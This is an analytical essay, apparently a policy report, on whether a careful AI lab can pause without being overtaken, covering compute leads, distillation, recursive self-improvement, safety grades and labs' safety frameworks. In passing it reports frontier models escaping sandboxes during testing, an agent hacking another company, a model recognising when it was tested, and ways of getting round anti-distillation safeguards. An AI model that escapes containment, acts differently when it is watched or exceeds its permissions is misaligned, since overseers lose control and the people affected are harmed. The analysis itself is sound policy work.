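The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's report of the estimate, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. Putting both numbers into the formula gives g = 16^(12/13), or 12.9, so effective compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year. This growth factor is inferred from the other two numbers, not measured separately. For example, compute could grow 4.3-fold each year while better methods tripled what labs get out of it.

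| Leader's compute advantage | Lead if effective compute grows 5-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 4 times | 10 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 256 times | 41 months | 26 months | 20 months |

A leader that increased its compute from 16 to 256 times its rival's would only double its lead. Two labs with similar compute should be within weeks of each other even if neither copies anything, which is roughly how Anthropic and OpenAI stand. Faster growth also shortens every lead, because the follower covers the same distance sooner.

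IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. In the formula, this is equivalent to cutting the leader's compute advantage from 16 times to four, or giving the follower four times as much compute. That fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on the same experiments with DeepSeek's R1.

The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured between releases. But ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is closer to nine months, because American labs hold models back for longer before release. If so, either distillation shortens the lead by only four months, or the lead without distillation would be longer than 13 months.

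ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. Another reason to think so is that the formula assumes the follower's methods are always as good as the leader's, so the 13-month lead already accounts for any help from papers, gossip and staff. If new methods instead reached the follower six months late, and methods became three times as efficient each year, the lead would grow by 6 × log 3 ÷ log 12.9 months, or 2.6 months, to almost 16.

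People disagree much more widely about how far distillation explains Chinese progress. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind because each one comes from a cycle of distillation and release. The steady lag is weak evidence for this, because the formula predicts one whenever the compute ratio and the growth rate are constant, even without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from a frontier model gives a student model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that this is the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing access would slow it much. Better defences against distillation would help to settle the question. If they work and IFP is right, the Chinese lag should grow by several months.

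### Defences and leaks

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, so customers see at most a summary. Both also run classifiers, programs that look for signs of extraction in the traffic, and Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove who they are. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent, ChinaTalk also reports.

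These cuts may matter less than their size suggests, because distillation needs little data. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1. The comparison is rough, because not every exchange is a usable example, but a distiller that keeps the best 1 per cent of its data will lose much less than 99 per cent of the benefit.

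Leaks are likely for other reasons too. Some resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them, so a developer can buy Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

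A lab's defences also protect it only if other labs have them too. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a joint mechanism against distillation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up by May 2026. The surest defence is to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts on its Mythos models, which the public can't use.

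Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a programmer uses Claude to write software, most of the tools it calls, such as those for editing files and running tests, run on the programmer's own computer, so the sequence of actions is visible even if the reasoning is hidden. A follower can train on those actions, run the code to see which attempts worked, and continue with its own RL. Coding was the main target of MiniMax's campaign and one of the targets of Alibaba's.

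It is less clear whether followers have come closest in coding. According to ChinaTalk, they have, and Alina Polyakova of the Center for European Policy Analysis notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max rank near the top of coding and agent leaderboards. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, describes the American lead in coding agents as large, with no sign of shrinking. Both views can be right if the leaderboards mostly test shorter tasks, since followers tend to fall further behind as tasks get longer.

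### Following is easier than passing

A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but Epoch AI counts only the follower's own innovations as a way to overtake. It adds that catching up first makes overtaking easier.

Suppose the leader stops improving and nobody else is ahead. By IFP's numbers, a follower that learns from the leader's outputs catches up after 6.5 months. If it can build on what it copied, it passes the leader soon afterwards. If distillation can take it no further, it passes only after month 13, when its own compute would have brought it to the same level. The actual timing is probably somewhere in between, because RL lets a model improve beyond the one it learned from on tasks that a computer can check.

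A lab that pauses alone can't count on those extra months. If another developer keeps moving, the follower will benefit from that developer's progress instead. The follower's dependence on the leaders matters more when they all slow at once, as in a slowdown across the American industry.

The best-known case of a Chinese follower catching up is DeepSeek's R1. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, says that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025 and that the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since. But no Chinese model has ever led the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek used an idea that OpenAI had shown to work, but it ran the reinforcement learning itself and published a method that others then used.

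Anthropic and Google DeepMind did take first place on the index from OpenAI, and both had compute on the leaders' scale. In an older case, copying helped a follower pass the leader. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and by 2023 was ahead of Google. OpenAI got Google's idea for free, but it also had a great deal of compute and its own ideas about how to use it.

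This record covers only a few years and a handful of companies, and it would look different if Chinese developers got as much compute as American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a White House claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, the compute gap is already smaller than the export rules intend. For now, the rivals most able to overtake a careful lab are companies with similar compute, which also depend least on that lab being ahead of them.

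## What could let one developer pull away

So far people have done most of the research behind new AI models, and developers' leads over one another have stayed short. Many in the field expect this to change with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The leader has the best model, so its research should speed up the most. If it also keeps that model to itself, rivals can't use it for their own research or train on its outputs. A lead of a few months might then become impossible to close, just as models become dangerous.

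### Three months on an accelerating curve

The capability gap between two developers is roughly the leader's head start in time multiplied by the speed of progress. At 14 ECI points a year, a follower three months behind stays 3.5 points behind. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag becomes a gap of 7 points.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that AI research speeds up steeply as models become more capable. Its capability scale runs from 0, when a model can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0, and growth in compute multiplies the speed by another 2.8. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and the first half of the scale takes about 15 of them.

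| Month | Leader's capability | Capability of a follower three months behind | Gap | Gap if growth were steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

When the leader finishes, a follower three months behind is halfway, and a follower one month behind is three quarters of the way. But a three-month lead is still three months, so a leader that needs four months for safety work will still be overtaken. The leader has a larger advantage while it stays ahead and a larger disadvantage if it falls behind.

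The curve is an assumption. Gan took the 18-month figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody knows what the halfway point on such a scale would look like in practice.

The table also assumes that the follower has only as much compute as the leader had three months earlier. If instead both labs' compute grows on the same schedule and the follower starts three months late, the follower has more compute at each level than the leader had. In Gan's equations, it then finishes only 1.1 months after the leader. A lab that starts at the same point as its rivals but has four times their compute finishes in about 11 months, almost seven months before them. On these assumptions, a large advantage in compute puts a lab much further ahead than a short head start does.

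### One project or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one project to race ahead when he debated Robin Hanson in 2008, long before large language models existed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his summary of the prediction as a "fast, local increase in capability". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours and "local" to mean inside a single project. An AI that gets better at AI research can use each improvement to find the next one, while outsiders still work at their old speed.

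Yudkowsky also doubted that outsiders could borrow much. In a 2008 post, *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, he argued that learned knowledge would be hard to transfer between AIs built in different ways. As evidence, he noted that developers at the time had no standard database of knowledge to buy and plug into a new system.

Hanson expected the gains to come from many inventors and to spread among them, as they had in earlier periods of growth. A project that depends on other people's tools and discoveries can hardly outgrow all those people combined. He also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) notes that this now looks less likely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Hanson's argument about many inventors doesn't depend on his prediction about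 uploads.

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be far faster than any growth in history. He argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first, because it is easier to build. That version would already bring nearly the same economic growth and military power. Competitors would therefore have systems almost as good by the time the best one arrives, and the leader would gain only the last small improvement.

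This argument fails if the last improvement is worth much more than the ones before it. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a project with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the capability. If all 20 are necessary, the project that finds the last one could jump from far below human ability to far above it.

The record so far favours Hanson and Christiano. Nearly all developers build on the transformer, and distillation is close to the trade that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Developers have also made money from each version and used that money to build a slightly better one. But Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI that can do the research itself, and no developer has shown an AI that can do this without people.

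Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project far ahead. In his model, every project uses all the public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries leads, even if the rest of the world makes far more. Suppose the leader makes 10 private discoveries a month and its closest rival makes 9, while both can use 50 public ones. After a year the leader is 12 discoveries ahead, which is only about six days of progress for the rival. Keeping discoveries private therefore gives a project little advantage until they start to speed up the research that produces more of them, as Kokotajlo expected they would.

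He also argued that a lead of a given length becomes more powerful as progress speeds up. In his view, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Today's leads are already at least as long as the short end of that range. He put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more. That probability deserves little weight because of the mistake he later acknowledged, but the conversion between slow and fast periods doesn't depend on it.

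### How much research AI already does

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The public scores up to mid-August don't show this acceleration, since the best model was still below Epoch AI's trend line. Unreleased models could account for the difference.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the labs' own measures:

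- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time. Models from 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

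All of these are evidence of heavy use, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. An engineer can merge more code without making more progress, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

Cunningham and eight other economists wanted to know whether the loop *sustains itself*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a lab added no more staff or chips. In their model, this happens when

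return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a lab needs to train a model of a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. The last term is about 6.5, because a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency raises the ECI by about 6.5 points. The middle term must therefore be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one ECI point better must add more than about 15 per cent to a lab's research effort.

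The best available estimate is that each point adds 9 per cent to engineering productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point added 9 per cent, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is too high. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year of rapid change, and the most recent points have probably added more than the earlier ones.

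The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. One estimate in the paper is a tenfold improvement each year. With the same growth in research effort, this raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which pushes the threshold back up. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In a note it published (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The estimate of 9 per cent against a threshold of 15 is some evidence that the loop is still too weak, but a lab shouldn't rely on it when deciding how much time it has.

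### What could stall the loop

AI might speed up only some parts of research. Suppose two steps each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, the total would fall only by half. A lab could pull ahead on such gains for a while and then stall, which would give followers time to catch up. Experiments may also limit how fast research can go. If each new idea still has to be tested on thousands of chips, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for tests to run.

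*Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly against runaway growth. In its account, models will become central to building their successors, but friction and repeated work will increase as a lab adds more compute and agents, which would keep progress closer to linear.

The loop may also work best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. One developer could then be far ahead at mathematics or cyberattacks while its rivals stayed close on everything else.

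### Speeding up together or moving apart

Even a self-sustaining loop of AI self-improvement doesn't have to favour one lab. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all the major American frontier labs automating their research at the same time, with effective workforces that could grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Amodei also describes self-improvement as starting across the industry.

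*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several labs that learn from one another. Each lab has a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures how much further improvement one improvement produces, after allowing for research getting harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next.

Take two identical labs with constant compute, and ignore delays. Let *s* be the effect of a lab's improvement on its own later research, and *t* its effect on the other lab's research. Burtsev's equations then give two conditions:

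- Progress at both labs speeds up if *s* + *t* is greater than 1.
- The capability gap between them grows only if *s* − *t* is greater than 1.

With *s* at 1.2 and *t* at 0.1, both labs speed up and the gap between them grows. If *t* rises to 0.4, both speed up more but the gap shrinks. The lead in months shrinks in both cases. It stays constant if nothing passes between the labs, and it never grows.

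A lead of months grows only if the labs differ in something besides their starting position. In Burtsev's scenario of closed laboratories, the leader has a stronger internal loop than its two rivals and shares little with them, and the gaps between the three gradually widen. In his open scenario, no lab could sustain acceleration alone, but strong sharing takes the group from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The scenarios still show that sharing can keep one developer from pulling away but can also bring dangerous systems sooner.

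Labs probably differ in how well they use AI for research. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicts that the race will depend on who builds the best feedback loop. Early in 2026, FutureSearch, which contributed to the timeline forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, ranked Anthropic first at automating its own research, OpenAI second and Google third, and predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year.

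### What *AI 2027* expected

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. By early 2026, AI assistants have made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would be without them, a bigger boost than its rivals get. Better training data and better ideas then build on each other, and by 2027 the company is using models far ahead of its rivals'.

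No company had pulled away like this by August 2026. At the start of the year, FutureSearch considered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI effectively tied on model quality. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on the ECI, with six other developers about four to six months behind.

The scenario may have been right about the mechanism but too early, or wrong about how many companies would benefit. The two labs that FutureSearch ranked highest for automated research had also moved ahead of the rest by August, as one would expect if automation had begun to matter. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single date and Google's position partly reflected which models it had chosen to release. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* happens in 2027, and public scores would not reveal a company that was pulling away with unreleased models.

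### Compute and secrecy

A developer could also pull away by obtaining much more compute than anyone else. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to train a better model. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this economic loop adds to the technical one. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors are enough to make growth explosive within six years. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors currently pay for most of what the labs spend. A lead in revenue will turn into a lead in compute only if investors stop funding the followers.

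Compute has not decided the order among the large American companies so far. Early in 2026 FutureSearch ranked five of them by compute, from most to least, as Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places on the ECI. Compute may matter more once AI does most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on its chips. Local opposition to data centres could limit how much compute even a rich leader can add. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

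Secrecy would help a leader most against followers that rely on distillation. If the Institute for Progress's estimate for distillation is right, withholding every strong model could eventually nearly double Chinese developers' lag. It would slow American rivals much less, because they have similar compute and automated research of their own.

A lab that withholds its best model also gives up the revenue from selling it. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. That was more plausible in 2019, when he could cite DeepMind's losses of roughly a billion dollars a year, than it is now, when labs need far more money for chips. A lab can recover some of the revenue by selling a weaker model while it uses the stronger one for research, but each model it sells gives followers something to learn from.

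Keeping the methods secret would also be hard. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it out anyway. Kokotajlo replied that an AI project leaks less than a whole economy, and that the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb, even with spies inside the American project. He expected research to become 10 to 100 times as fast while leaks and spying became only slightly more frequent, so a leader could get much further ahead between leaks. But an AI lab's secrets are easier to use than a bomb design, because a follower with stolen weights and enough chips immediately has a working AI researcher.

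## Whether the developers close behind are less careful

Overtaking a safety-minded lab makes the world less safe only if the developer that moves ahead is less careful. People who use the argument tend to assume that the further behind a developer is, the less careful it is. The fullest public evidence on this is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year on the American school scale, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

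### Grades and distance from the front

The table shows each developer's grades from July 2026, its December grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and its distance from the front. The distances come from Epoch AI's capability index for 13 August 2026, converted to time at 14 index points per year.

| Developer | Months behind, August 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
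|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 0.7 | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Moonshot AI | 4.4 | none | none | none | none |
| Google DeepMind | 4.6 | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | 5.4 | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 6.3 | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Meta | 6.3 | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
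| Z.ai | 9.0 | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| MiniMax | 12.6 | none | none | none | none |
| Mistral AI | 17.1 | none | F (0.33) | F | F |

The safety frameworks grade covers a company's published policy on what it will do as its models become dangerous. The existential safety grade covers its plans and research on controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One passage of the July index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

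Across the nine graded companies, the rank correlation between capability and overall grade is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders. This seems to support the assumption, but nearly all of the correlation comes from the two ends of the table. The three most capable companies have the three best grades, and Mistral is last on both counts. Among the five in between, which were five to nine months behind, the correlation is slightly negative. Five companies are too few to support a conclusion, but there is no sign that the more distant ones take less care. In December the five all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, although two months later xAI was three and a half months behind the front and Meta was 20.

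Care therefore seems to drop in a single step, from Google DeepMind's 2.01 to Meta's 1.32, and stay low after that. This matters for how long a careful lab can pause. If Anthropic had stopped improving its models in mid-August, only OpenAI, whose grade is about 0.4 points lower than Anthropic's, would have passed it within three months. Alibaba, with a D-, and xAI, with an F, would also have passed it within five and a half months. Amodei thinks the Chinese developers are further back than the August scores suggest. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he puts their models generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

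The table has no grade for Moonshot, although Moonshot was the closest follower of the top two in August. The institute chose its companies partly from leaderboard rankings of 11 April 2026, three months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

### How the panel reaches its grades

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports and a survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, then grade the areas they know best. They grade each company against fixed standards rather than against the other companies, but each expert decides how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averages their grades within each of six domains and then averages the six results.

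Under this method, a company's record on current harms, which includes user privacy and the watermarking of AI output, counts as much as its plans for keeping control of advanced AI. Only the control plans have much to do with a race to dangerous capabilities, and every company did badly on them, with weak plans at the leading companies and almost none at the others. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which they placed above the rest mainly for their past research and their support for outside researchers.

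The grades also depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this, even though a careless rival could catch up by stealing them. Five of the nine companies answered the July survey, and those five took the top five places. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Careful companies may well be more open, but a careful company that published little would still score badly.

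This problem is probably worst for the Chinese companies. Chinese law requires them to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and in December the Future of Life Institute noted that such rules gave them a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators. But the July edition attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to regulation, and describes leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity". It shouldn't matter for the overtaking argument whether care comes from the company or from the law, provided that somebody enforces the law. A legal duty may last longer than a voluntary commitment, since a company can't drop it when a competitor gets close.

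The experts disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. One expert also complained that the current harms domain, which relies heavily on benchmarks, did not fully represent the harm that AI does.

Tests of the models themselves rank the leaders differently. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest model on nearly all general capability benchmarks but only ninth on a risk index. That index averages six tests, including how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards and whether it gives false answers under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, released a week later, ranked second on capability and safest on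 the risk index. Developers with almost equally capable models can thus differ a good deal in how their models behave. Opus 4.5 may look somewhat better on such tests than it really is, because Anthropic's own audit found that it tended to recognize when it was being tested.

The leaders have had safety failures despite their good grades. In 2026, models at OpenAI and other frontier labs escaped their safeguards and sandboxes (isolated test environments) during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These incidents are weak evidence that the leaders are less careful than their followers, because a model must be capable to escape and a developer must be attentive to notice and disclose it. They cast more doubt on whether the leaders are careful at all. The July grades don't reflect anything that came to light after 3 June, when the institute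 stopped collecting evidence.

### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of controlling how people use it. In 2024 Anthropic described four protections it planned for models with dangerous abilities. It would limit who got access, screen requests and answers in real time, review conversations afterwards, and respond quickly to any new jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards). All four depend on the developer running the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but the user can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

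Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. Anthropic could switch the model off because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. No government could get an open-weight model switched off after thousands of people had copied it.

Open release therefore makes safety depend on everyone who downloads the model, whereas the safety of a closed model depends mostly on its developer's care. If one user in a thousand is reckless, the chance that a thousand independent downloads include at least one by a reckless person is 63 per cent. In December the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, and that advice applies equally to the Chinese developers that publish theirs. Open-weight models trail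 the frontier by only months, so strict access rules at the leading labs delay public access to a capability but don't prevent it.

The danger of openly releasing a model is mainly misuse, such as help with a cyberattack. Open release does less to help a reckless user become a leading developer, because building a more capable successor takes far more compute than running a downloaded model.

### Caution that depends on rivals

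The better-graded labs have made some of their caution conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the early versions listed levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes nearly the full overtaking argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful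 one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened.

In place of the old pledge, the policy has two commitments to delay:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
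- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so as cheaply as the rival did. It does not necessarily promise to delay in order to do this.

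Neither commitment to delay covers the case at the centre of the overtaking argument, in which a careless rival is close behind. The first doesn't apply when a rival is close, and the second doesn't apply when that rival is careless. In that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. It has not said how many months make a lead significant, but its visible lead over OpenAI in August was three weeks. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to know which case it is in. Both commitments require clear or strong evidence, so when Anthropic is uncertain, it will usually be free to continue.

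The change has some merit. If the premises of the overtaking argument are true, a lab that paused regardless of its rivals could make matters worse, and a promise that a lab would break under pressure has little value. But the conditional promise is weakest when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by labs worthless. He also asks why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

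OpenAI had added a rival-dependent clause ten months before Anthropic did. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that it requires for models with dangerous abilities. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions. It would

1. confirm that the risks had actually changed,
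2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
3. judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's appendix, because OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it meets all four. Their weakness is that OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers. The clause allowing adjustments drew criticism when it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. Open-weight models make that clause more likely to matter, because a developer that publishes its weights can't offer safeguards comparable to those of a closed service. Any open-weight model that OpenAI considered high-risk could therefore justify an adjustment.

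The clause may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios reports that in August the company said it was rewriting the framework. By its own account, OpenAI has meanwhile become stricter in practice. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and OpenAI monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools.

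Google DeepMind's earlier Frontier Safety Frameworks also contained commitments to pause. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel judged that the company had since effectively voided them, and that Meta had retreated from its own. Another said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The dates don't fully support this, since OpenAI's clause came first. The panel's more general worry is easier to accept. If every lab may relax its rules when a competitor does, each relaxation gives the others grounds for another, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all.

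### The race to the top

Amodei's main example of competition raising standards is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media apply the same kind of pressure.

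Several practices have spread partly by imitation. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, partly as an example for others, and by July 2026 five of the nine companies in the index had one. Imitation explains only part of this, because American and European laws were about to require much of what these frameworks contain.

Access for outside evaluators is a clearer case, because OpenAI followed Anthropic within about nine weeks, though in a weaker form. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not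 to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they give less access than Altman promised.

OpenAI may also have borrowed from Anthropic's constitution, a written set of principles for how Claude should behave. In October OpenAI reorganised its model guidelines around five values, including honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes the resemblance, but adds that the change followed scrutiny of OpenAI over an incident in which one of its agents hacked another company. OpenAI may have been reacting to the events of that summer more than to Anthropic's example.

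Bad practices spread too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The index offers a rough test of whether good or bad practices are spreading more. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both December and July, seven scored lower the second time, and only Meta improved. The average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three barely moved, while the other five fell by about a quarter of a point on average, so the followers were not catching up with the leaders on safety during those months. The comparison is not exact, because some of the experts had changed and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Half a year is a short time for practices to spread. Even so, if good practices were spreading strongly, more than one company should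 have improved.

### Whether joining the race speeds it up

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he concedes part of the main objection, that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore sets off two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they do not justify faster progress. Someone who thinks good engineering and moderate caution will be enough could accept the same trade-off, so much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

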